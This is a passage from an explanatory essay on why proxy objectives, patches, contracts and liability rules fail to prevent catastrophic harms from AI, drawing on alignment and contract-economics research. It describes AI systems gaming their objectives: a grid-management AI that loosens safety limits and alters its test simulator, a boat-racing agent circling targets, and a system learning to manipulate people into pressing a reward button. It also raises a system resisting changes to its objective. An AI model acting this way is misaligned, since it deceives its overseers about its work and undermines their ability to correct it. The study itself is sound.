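The theorems also assume complete optimisation. They describe where the robot ends up but not how long it takes to get there. In the website example, a robot that stopped anywhere between the first and third rows of the table would have left people better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, even an objective that contains very little information about what people want can be useful to an agent with suitably limited capabilities. Under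 further conditions, a highly capable agent with the same objective causes a catastrophe. Good results from today's systems are therefore weak evidence that the same objectives will be safe in much more capable systems.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a proxy that can change. At regular intervals, a human looks at the world and either keeps the robot's objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. These checks are not enough by themselves, because the robot might destroy a great deal of some attribute missing from its proxy, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the human can react. If that is possible, only switching the robot off immediately guarantees against a loss.

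They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers a missing attribute only to free resources that it uses for the proxy. The human can then choose attributes by their sensitivity:

sensitivity = extra utility from a little more of the attribute ÷ extra resources it uses

If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, any small efficient improvement in it also improves true utility. This stops being true once the robot moves too far, so the human has to update the proxy before then.

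In the website example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. So the designers' proxy was right at first, but it was a mistake to keep it after all four attributes had reached 5, where the sensitivities are equal and true utility peaks at 20.

Another remedy is to make the robot hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This would achieve nothing in this example, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources, and ad revenue and engagement quality use the other two. Combining the remedies works better. The human repeatedly gives the robot the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. It might first trade diversity for ad revenue until both are at 5, then do the same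 with well-being and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible state.

For updating to work, the human has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those that the proxy leaves out. The robot has to change the world slowly enough for the human to keep up, and must not obstruct the updates. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they value, and if they could, they might not need a proxy. Even when people can measure a harm, they may be slow to update, as Ireland was with NOx.

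Neth also considers the less demanding approach of stopping the optimiser when things get worse and then trying a better proxy. People would only need to know whether true utility was rising or falling. But the damage may appear only after a delay, and they may not be able to tell whether the optimiser caused it. An irreversible catastrophe might give them no chance to stop the optimiser in time.

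### The nearest unblocked strategy

When designers see a system do something harmful, they can keep its objective and add a rule or penalty against what it did. The "nearest unblocked strategy" argument suggests that this often fails. The system chose the harmful plan because that plan scored well, and similar plans probably score almost as well. Unless the new rule covers all of them, the system is likely to switch to one the rule doesn't cover, which may be just as dangerous.

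Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in an online post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase, so its designers add a rule, or patch, against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase, so they add a rule about blue vases. The same thing happens with vases of other colours.

The search model gives a rough idea of how many patches designers might need. With 1,000 plans, an average of 0.3 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one. With 100,000 plans the average is about 3, and with 10 million it is about 28. If each patch blocked only one plan, the designers would need that many patches on average before the optimiser chose a harmless plan. They would need more for a stronger optimiser, because it would find harmful plans that the weaker one had missed.

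The argument applies best to complicated settings where nobody can describe exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a rule against playing in the centre leaves no loophole. Chess is far more complicated, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers do not need a growing list of patches to specify what counts as winning.

A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early case from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's search led Lenat to use warships as tenders, so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one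 new tactic, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

### Learning a general rule from patches

A person who hears "don't break white vases" understands that other vases matter too. Armstrong asked whether an AI system could also treat each patch as an example of a more general rule. Learning not to break any vases is relatively easy, but he hoped that a system given patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" could infer very different ones, such as "Don't imprison small children." If so, a list of known harms could also protect against unlisted harms.

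One reader answered that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that extend to new cases, and that a rule about all vases is simpler than a rule about each colour. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is also the simplest one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be the simplest rule that fits everything the system has seen. Armstrong had raised a similar worry, that the system might just learn to manipulate people. He later said he no longer really agreed with his post.

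In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyse a similar question mathematically. They describe what people want as a large population of specific requirements, each with its own test and pass mark. Developers train a system on some of these requirements, then test it on new ones drawn at random from the same population. Suppose they draw 600 new requirements, check each with 35 examples, and accept the system only if it passes all 600. A system that violates more than 1% of all requirements by at least 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

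Rare requirements are much harder to cover. To lower the 1% to one in a million by the same method, the developers would need about 6 million new requirements, and the one in a million that the system still violates could be the one that prevents a catastrophe. The guarantee covers only the population of requirements they draw from. If none of those concern imprisoning children, a perfect result provides no evidence about whether the system would do it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it respects the ones it has never seen, which is close to what Armstrong asked.

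### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund and colleagues estimate how much designers would have to tell a highly capable agent for a fixed objective to be safe. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, and settings in which random behaviour is harmless but pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill is disastrous. In one of their examples, an AI system manages the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high, so the system loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Designers could patch each of these failures, but there are too many possible ones to list in advance.

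Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the information that the objective must contain about what people want:

information in bits ≥ D ÷ a

D reflects roughly how many bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. A capable agent has some chance of being able to bring about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest of these averages. When a is small, dividing by it makes the bound large. This reflects the fact that designers who don't know which outcomes will be possible have to identify many safe ones.

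The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumptions. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if performance counts as safe above 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, and a is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with the data developers use to train AI systems. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version allows perfect learning within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, which is still the opposite of what Armstrong hoped for. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually updating the objective could avoid the problem.

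Even a complete list may not be enough if the prices are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently from people. Fully optimising such a proxy always ends at a state where raising one attribute means lowering another, but at least one such proxy leads to the state that people like least among these. In the website example, that state has 10 of one attribute and none of the others, which gives a true utility of 10, less than the 14.1 that came from leaving two attributes out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds a related problem when an objective gives even a small reward for something that is useful only as a means. In its main example, the best policy under that objective stays at the means and never reaches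 the real goal.

Cross and colleagues also consider a developer who can ensure that a system's values closely match people's in almost every state of the world. If the possible states form a continuum, there is always a set of values that meets this condition but leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. They prove this by adding a very narrow spike of high value at that state. They acknowledge that such values are unnatural, and that the proof shows only that they exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

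## Whether a list of harms can be completed

People who write contracts face much the same difficulty as people who list harms, and economists and lawyers have studied it for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete agreement does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Real contracts are almost always incomplete in this way, and the reasons also apply to lists of harms.

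### Why contracts have gaps

Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The designers did not foresee that it could score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Similarly, a regulator who listed harms when chatbots could only write text might charge for false statements but not for unauthorised purchases.

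In other cases, people foresee the general problem but would find it too hard to describe every form it could take. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant owner who signs a long contract with a coal mine. The owner wants pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the owner doesn't know which will matter in ten years. A charge for manipulation by AI systems would face a similar problem. People can foresee the harm, but the regulator would have to distinguish manipulation from advertising, teaching and encouragement in every setting where people use AI.

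LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, suspect that the number of rules needed to express a principle such as "do no harm" grows very quickly, perhaps exponentially, with the range of actions open to an agent. They argue by analogy with neural networks, which can capture judgements people make intuitively. The number of simple rules needed to reproduce a network exactly can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The analogy is suggestive at best, since a rule book might work well without reproducing people's moral judgements exactly. But they also note that a company pressing against a legal limit tends to operate right at that limit, so small drafting errors can matter a great deal.

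A third kind of gap involves facts that the parties can see but a court cannot verify. A garage owner can pay mechanics for each repair they complete, because anyone can count repairs. The owner may also know which mechanics tell customers the truth about what their cars need, but would struggle to prove it. A company's engineers and an inspector might all see that the company had rushed its safety tests, though every form was in order. The regulator could not then enforce a charge for careless testing, however well it had described the offence.

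More imagination can narrow the first kind of gap and more drafting the second, but neither makes a fact easier to prove.

People also leave gaps on purpose. Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka argue that explicit clauses can make a contract harder to renegotiate, according to a blog post about their paper (Organizations and Markets, *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, 2013). A government might have a similar reason to keep its list short and add to it as it learns. That is sensible for harms it can repair, as Ireland did with NOx, but not for irreversible ones.

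A list can also handle unforeseen outcomes by excluding them. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) treats a contract as a list of outcomes, and the parties commit not to consider anything that is not on it. If they forget an outcome, they lose the opportunity to choose it. A price list has the opposite default, because an agent may take any unlisted action without paying.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

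A regulator may know about a second harm but be unable to measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how this affects the best reward for what can be measured. They start from a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics argued for a fixed salary instead, because they feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

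In their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks. For a price on harm, the first task could be reducing listed harm and the second reducing unlisted harm. The regulator can measure only the first, and not perfectly. It pays the agent an amount α for each measured unit of listed harm it avoids, plus or minus a fixed sum, which affects effort in the same way as charging α for each unit it causes. The agent weighs its pay against the cost of its effort and dislikes uncertain income. The best α is:

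α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The symbols mean the following:

- B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to society of a little more effort on the listed and the unlisted harm.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly another hour on each task becomes more costly to the agent as it does more of that task.
- C₁₂ measures how much an extra hour on one task raises the cost of an hour on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete for the agent's attention and negative if they help each other.
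- r is the agent's dislike of risk.
- σ² is the variance of the error in measuring the first task.

For each extra hour the agent spends preventing the listed harm, it spends C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer hours preventing the unlisted one. The numerator therefore subtracts the unlisted harm that a higher charge would cause. The denominator lowers the charge further when measurement is poor, because the agent then bears risk for errors it cannot control. With perfect measurement and B₁ equal to 1, the formula becomes the earlier rule that the best price is 1 − k.

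Suppose that an hour on either task prevents one unit of harm, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ also be 1, C₁₂ be 0.5, and r × σ² be one third. The top line is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The bottom line is 1 + ⅓ × (1 − 0.25) = 1.25. The best charge is therefore 0.4, or 40 cents for each euro of listed harm. Changing B₂ and C₁₂ gives these results:

| Case | B₂ | C₁₂ | Best charge per euro of listed harm |
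|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks do not affect each other | 1 | 0 | €0.75 |
| The tasks compete | 1 | 0.5 | €0.40 |
| They compete, and unlisted harm is twice as serious | 2 | 0.5 | €0 |
| They compete, and unlisted harm is three times as serious | 3 | 0.5 | −€0.40 |
| The tasks help each other | 1 | −0.5 | €1.20 |

Measurement error alone lowers the best charge from €1 to €0.75, and competition between the tasks lowers it to €0.40. In the fourth case the charge becomes a subsidy, as it did when k was greater than 1.

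The formula holds only if the agent would put some effort into both tasks anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers encourage some higher-level thinking even if nobody pays them extra for it. A company that would never look for unlisted hazards has no such effort to reduce, although it may still have harmful plans to switch to. A lower charge on listed harm therefore protects more when an agent has scruples or professional pride, or fears for its reputation.

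Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an unmeasured task that is essential. Homeowners who hire a builder seldom include a penalty for finishing late, even though delays are common and disruptive. They suggest this is because courtesy and attention to detail matter too, and the homeowner can't measure them. In their model, the job is worthless without these qualities, which compete with speed for the builder's attention. Any reward for speed then diverts all the builder's attention to it, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. Avoiding a catastrophe could be an essential task of this kind, since no reduction in customer complaints would make up for neglecting it.

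Instead of weakening the charge, an employer can restrict what the agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure. The employer can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker with strong incentives, and the others to a second worker on steadier pay. An AI company could similarly have a separate team look for unknown hazards, with salaries that don't depend on release dates or incident counts.

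### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Someone still has to decide the questions a contract does not settle, and economists call the right to do so a residual control right. Sanford Grossman and Hart built a theory of ownership on this idea in 1986, and Hart developed it with John Moore in 1990. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it.

In Hart's coal example, suppose ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and coal with more ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine may supply high-ash coal. The power plant has built next door and cannot cheaply buy elsewhere, so the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal. If the plant had bought the mine beforehand, it could order coal with less ash.

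Buying the mine also has a drawback. A manager who owns the mine can try a better way of running it and keep the gains, but as an employee, the same manager needs permission and may lose much of the benefit to the owner. The manager therefore has less reason to look for improvements. Under the theory, control should go to whichever side's efforts matter more, counting only efforts that a contract cannot specify.

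Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the theory to private prisons in 1997. Government contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in detail. They are much less complete on the use of force and the quality of guards, so a company can save money by hiring unqualified guards. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. The three concluded that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak, but that private rubbish collection makes sense.

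Pricing harm leaves residual control with the agent, who may take any unlisted action without permission. This encourages new ideas, which is valuable when the worst unlisted outcome is mild. The prison example suggests the opposite arrangement when an agent can save money at the expense of something vital that the contract does not cover. For AI, that could mean requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before taking certain actions.

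The case for moving control may be stronger for AI than for coal. Once the power plant knows that ash matters, it can pay the mine for better coal, but most people at risk from an AI catastrophe have no contract with the developer and may not learn of the danger in time to bargain.

Control can shift from one side to the other. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital, which found that contracts often give investors control of the board if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A regulator could similarly take control of an AI project after a warning sign. But it would have to choose the sign in advance, and some unlisted harms might not produce it.

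The right to decide is also of little use without knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority (the right to make a choice) from real authority (the ability to make it in practice). An engineer who is allowed to switch off an AI system but cannot follow what it is doing has only formal authority.

### Charging for damage without naming its cause

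In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) make an influential objection to the assumption that people must describe a situation in order to contract for it. They note that people care about physical events because of how those events affect their payoffs. The standard theory already assumes that people can foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The power plant, for example, has to anticipate that the mine might exploit it, or it would have no reason to buy the mine. Maskin and Tirole argue that people who can foresee this much can write a contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

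In a simple case, a buyer will need one particular good but cannot yet say which. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes. The buyer then either accepts it at an agreed price, equal to the value of the right good, or rejects it and pays nothing. The buyer will reject the wrong good, so the seller has good reason to offer the right one, and neither party has to describe it beforehand.

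In harder cases the contract has to give people a reason to tell the truth about what has happened. Hart explains how this could work for the coal mine. Suppose the contract pays the mine more when its costs are higher, and both sides know the true cost is 10 but cannot prove it in court. If the manager claims it is 16, the power plant can challenge this by claiming it is 10. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and must choose whether to supply coal at 13, halfway between the two claims. At a true cost of 10, supplying would earn a profit of 3, so the manager accepts, which exposes the lie, and the plant receives the fine. If the true cost were 16, supplying would lose 3, so the manager would refuse and the plant would pay a fine for a false challenge. Knowing this, the manager tells the truth from the start and nobody pays a fine.

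If this reasoning extends to harms, society doesn't need a complete list of their causes. It could charge a company one euro for each euro of damage it does to other people, however the damage comes about, roughly as strict liability already does. An optimiser would then gain nothing by switching from a familiar cause of damage to an unfamiliar one, because it would pay either way.

Maskin and Tirole's result depends on several conditions:

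- The parties have the same beliefs about the possible payoffs and how their own choices affect them.
- Both of them learn afterwards what has happened.
- A court can check whether any proposed action is possible, and can enforce penalties.
- The parties can name in advance a fallback that will always be possible and that both like less than what the contract promises.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate. If they cannot, the result still holds as long as they are at least slightly averse to risk and penalties can be as large as necessary.
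- The contract is welfare-neutral. This means that if two situations differ only in ways that do not affect what the parties want, the contract leaves them equally well off in both.

The welfare neutrality condition causes the most trouble for a price on harm. Maskin and Tirole illustrate it with a worker whose product comes out blue if the worker tries hard and red if not. Nobody cares about the colour itself, but a contract that mentions it can reward effort directly by paying only for blue products. If nobody foresaw that colour would reveal effort, no later game of claims and challenges can reveal the colour, because it doesn't change what either side wants.

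Damage that has already occurred can be like the colour. Once a flood has ruined someone's house, the owner may want as much money as possible whether the loss was €100,000 or €200,000, so no choice that a court could offer would reveal the true figure. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that where payment has to depend on past performance of this sort, the measures "have to be describable ex ante" (in advance). So a scheme that charges for damage must at least specify how to measure it, for instance in deaths or repair costs, and a court must be able to verify the result, but the scheme need not specify what causes the damage.

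With that restriction, the objection is convincing for many accidents. If an AI agent corrupts a hospital's billing records in a way nobody foresaw, a court can still add up the cost of repairing them and charge for it. The scheme does not cover harms that are hard to measure or to trace to anyone, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read.

### The replies, and whether a catastrophe meets the conditions

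Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. Ilya Segal published a related model the same year. As Hart later summarised these models, contracts remain incomplete if neither side minds risk, no third party can receive the fines, and the two sides can always renegotiate at the end. The last two assumptions undermine the coal mine's fine, because the two sides would agree to keep the money instead of handing it to an outsider. A manager who expected to share in it might have less to fear from lying.

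Hart called these strong assumptions and said he was not comfortable with them. He found it more telling that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their mechanism, he knew of no one who had ever used one like it. He also cited work by Aghion and others showing that such mechanisms can fail if the parties' shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect. He concluded that people are not fully rational. According to an article on VoxEU, an economics website, the objection changed the direction of his research. In the theory he later developed with Moore, people who feel they got a bad deal keep to the letter of the contract but perform less well.

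The two sides are closer than this history suggests. Maskin and Tirole saw their result as a reason to develop a theory of less than perfect rationality, and did not propose using their mechanisms in practice. Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) likewise describes a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they cannot write things down. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin accepts that being unable to describe events can matter when the theorem's conditions do not hold.

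A catastrophe caused by AI would violate most of these conditions. Developers, regulators and the public disagree about how likely one is. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn what had happened, bring a challenge or collect a fine. Even if the courts survived, the penalty could far exceed what the company owned. The change might also be irreversible, in which case people could not agree to return to the way things were.

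Smaller disasters meet more of the conditions. If an AI system caused a week-long failure of a country's payment network, courts would still be open and could estimate much of the loss, and a large developer might be able to pay a good part of it. A charge on damage could therefore discourage unforeseen accidents up to a certain size. It would also discourage larger accidents with the same causes, if the company took care to avoid all of those causes. It would not discourage plans whose only serious risk was a disaster too large to charge for.

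### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objective a designer gives an AI system is an incomplete contract. Designers cannot think of everything, and they save effort by leaving out cases they could have covered. They also want some things they do not know how to express as a reward, much as people want things that a court cannot verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the resulting mismatch between objectives and what people want "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and say designers should look for the best incomplete objective.

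Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a limit of this comparison. Human workers have their own interests, whereas an AI system gets its objective from its designer. But once the system pursues that objective, any gap between it and what people want creates a conflict of interest much like the one between employer and worker. A more advanced system might even resist a change to its objective, as a worker with a contract can demand payment for accepting a new one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers should choose the first objective with later changes in mind.

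They also apply the lesson of the multitask model. Asking a robot to fetch coffee includes asking it not to hurt anyone in the break room, though the designer may think of this as a single task. Designers of a self-driving car can fairly easily reward quick and lawful arrival, but consideration for other drivers is hard to reward. The car may drive better overall if designers reward speed less strongly than they could, or not at all.

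Another of their suggestions resembles a charge on damage in general. In economics, one way to align a manager's interests with a company's is to sell the manager the company. Similarly, an AI system could be given a share in the results of the whole activity. They mention the Google software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. A narrow score for correct tags might count this as a few ordinary mistakes. The mislabelling probably also harmed Google's standing with users, advertisers and employees, so a score that included this harm would have registered more of the damage. But such a score can include only damage that people notice and react to.

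Later work has built on the paper without rejecting its main claim. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models. It agrees that complete contracts are infeasible for AI systems but describes the implications for these models as "underexplored". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts incomplete contracting among the economic ideas behind current training and oversight methods.

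Two papers have tried to make the idea more exact. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) criticises Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework, and replaces it with an optimisation problem in which a designer chooses a reward knowing how the system will respond. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems that exploit flaws in their scores. It argues that the model suits AI unusually well because the structure of the performance measure is so transparent. If that is right, designers may be able to predict which tasks a system will neglect, but only among the tasks they already know about.

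### How law and custom fill the gaps

Incomplete contracts between people usually work well enough, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute to law and custom. Their example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, but in use a vase of water stands in its path. Its objective doesn't cover vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract paid only for moving boxes would walk around the vase.

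A human worker treats the contract as containing implied terms, obligations that nobody wrote down but a court or the community would recognise. Breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and most people would also feel guilty. These penalties apply even if the contract never mentions vases. Implied terms can also work in the worker's favour. If the employer locks the door, for example, the worker does not have to finish the job.

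Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could write all these norms into an objective, because what counts as wrong depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for people with urgent injuries, perhaps nobody would care about the vase. But the patients may care very much if they believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that AI systems learn to predict what a community would condemn, and treat it as a penalty. This resembles Armstrong's hope that a system could learn a general rule from patches, except that the system would learn from a whole society's laws and customs.

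Current language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can usually tell that people would object to a broken vase. The harder half of the proposal is ensuring that a system gives such objections enough weight when ignoring them would raise its score.

Implied terms also restrain companies, because employees bring ordinary norms to work. An engineer may refuse to build something the law permits, or warn others about it. A company that handed more decisions to AI systems would lose some of this restraint, unless the systems had learned to respect the same norms.

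Even people apply law and custom to new situations by comparing them with old ones. A worker who has never seen a particular vase still knows that people don't want their property broken. But an unprecedented catastrophe may have a cause that looks harmless to everyone involved, and then no one would object on legal or moral grounds until the damage was done.

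## Why catastrophic harms are hard to charge for even when listed

Any list of harms from AI would include an engineered pandemic. Even if a law defined it, set the damages and named the companies that must pay, those companies might still have little financial reason to prevent it. A price deters only those who expect to pay it. After a catastrophe, the company may not have the money, and its managers may have collected their rewards years earlier. A regulator could charge in advance instead, but only if it can estimate the risk.

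### When the harm is larger than the company

A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. Liability of $100,000 has the same effect on this person as liability of $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

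Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $50 trillion, or $500 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Even if the law makes the company liable for all the harm, liability puts a price on at most 1% of it.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm at a 1% risk | Largest expected payment | Share of harm priced |
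|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| $50 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion | 1% |

A safety measure that halved the risk of the $50 trillion disaster would be worth $250 billion to society but would save the company only $2.5 billion in expected damages, so the company would turn it down at a price of $3 billion. Shavell points out that such a company will also take up activities it should avoid altogether. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

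The limit on payment can also change which harmful plan a company prefers. If the AI company had another plan that was certain to do $10 billion of harm, it would have to pay the full $10 billion. The plan with a 1% risk of disaster does 50 times as much expected harm, but the company would expect to pay half as much. Liability for all damage removes the advantage of unlisted causes, but it gives a judgment-proof company a reason to prefer rare, enormous harms to frequent, moderate ones.

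Managers have other reasons to avoid a disaster, since it might ruin their reputations or kill them, but they have those reasons whether or not the law sets a price.

### Remedies for the judgment-proof problem

Part of the problem is specific to strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs $4 billion and the law requires it. Under strict liability, the company's expected cost is $6.5 billion with the measure ($4 billion plus half of the original $5 billion) and $5 billion without it, so it doesn't buy the measure. Under negligence, the cost with the measure falls to $4 billion, so the company buys it. Shavell proves the general result that a negligence rule can produce proper care from companies whose assets are too small for strict liability to do so. But the court has to know what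 proper care is, and a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the risk that remains.

Compulsory insurance could in principle go further. If the 1% risk recurred every year, a fair premium for full cover against the $50 trillion disaster would be $500 billion a year, so the company would give up the activity unless it was worth that much. Few companies would buy such cover voluntarily, because part of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's first example, that part is seven-tenths of the premium.

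Insurance can also make a company less careful. If the insurer cannot see how careful a customer is, a customer who is fully insured gains nothing from taking care. Shavell describes an electricity company worth $200 million that has to insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. It might skip extra inspections and staff training that the insurer cannot observe, although it might have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at stake.

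A government could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 and a worst case of several million, and its owner might easily be able to pay the expected loss but not the worst case. No company has $50 trillion in assets, so a rule requiring enough to cover a disaster of that size would exclude every company.

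When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes, courts can make its parent company or shareholders pay, which helps if they are richer and can control what the company does. Prison can deter managers who have nothing left to lose financially. Weil would add punitive damages in near-miss cases, but this works only if near misses occur. None of these remedies would raise enough money to pay for the largest disasters, though the threat of prison does not depend on money.

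### Rewards that arrive before the disaster

An agent that could cover the charge for a disaster may still risk causing one if it collects its rewards first. Economists have studied this problem in investment funds, where a manager can earn good returns for years by taking a small chance of losing everything.

Suppose a manager with no skill puts a fund into a bet that has a 10% chance each year of losing everything and otherwise gains 11.1%. The bet is fair, because a 90% chance of $111.10 is worth almost exactly $100. But investors see a steady gain of 11% a year for as long as the fund survives. It has a 59% chance of surviving five years, by which time each $100 has become $169. If the manager takes 20% of each year's gain on a $100 million fund, the expected fee in the first year is $2 million, which is also the investors' expected loss.

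An unskilled manager can use the same trick to copy a skilled manager's record. A fair bet can turn $1 into $2 with a probability of one half, or into $10 with a probability of one tenth, and the manager can choose bets so that the gains arrive in any pattern. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) uses an argument of this kind to show that unskilled managers can exploit any fee structure that has no penalty for poor results. Per dollar of expected returns, they can earn at least as much in fees as the most skilled managers.

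Investors might respond by delaying the fees. A five-year wait would cut the manager's chance of collecting them to 59%, but the bet would still pay better than admitting to having no skill. Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* calculates limits on how much unskilled managers can take of the fees meant for skilled ones, and finds that the amount remains substantial even if investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties. The published version proves that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their past returns. To tell them apart, investors have to see what the managers hold and how they trade.

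An AI company with a good safety record may resemble the fund. Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or to run a 10% yearly risk of disaster. After five years without a disaster, the regulator should still think there is a 37% chance that the company is risky. If the yearly risk in question is only 1%, that chance is 49%, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from five good years. By then, the company has paid its bonuses and some early shareholders have sold their shares. The comparison holds even if nobody is dishonest, since a company may not know that its product carries the risk.

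A trained AI system can have a problem similar to the judgment-proof problem, even though its developers can make the penalty for a disaster as large as they like. A system that learns by trial and error responds to penalties it has received. If an action leads to disaster once in a million attempts, a system that tries it 100,000 times in training has only about a 10% chance of receiving the penalty even once. In the other 90% of cases, the action appears to carry no penalty. Developers can make disasters more common in simulated training, but they have to know which disasters to simulate.

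Fund investors can protect themselves by looking inside the fund, and the same remedy would apply to AI. A regulator who knew how a company tested its systems, or how a system chose its actions, would not have to wait for the risk to show up in the track record.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A tax on the risk itself would avoid both of these problems, because the company would pay before any disaster. To set the tax, the regulator needs to know the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible disaster's harm multiplied by its probability. For some risks, this sum may be infinite. If disasters ten times as large are only ten times less likely, each tenfold step in size adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. The total is finite if the probability falls fast enough, for example by a factor of a hundred at each step.

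In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that ordinary statistical reasoning can lead to the first kind of result. He considered how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. That unit is worth more in a poorer future, so the answer depends on how likely very poor futures are.

If economists knew the exact spread of possible outcomes, and the outcomes followed a bell curve, the answer would be finite. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a curve that looks much like the original in the middle and has fatter tails. Far out in the bad tail, the contribution of each outcome is roughly proportional to:

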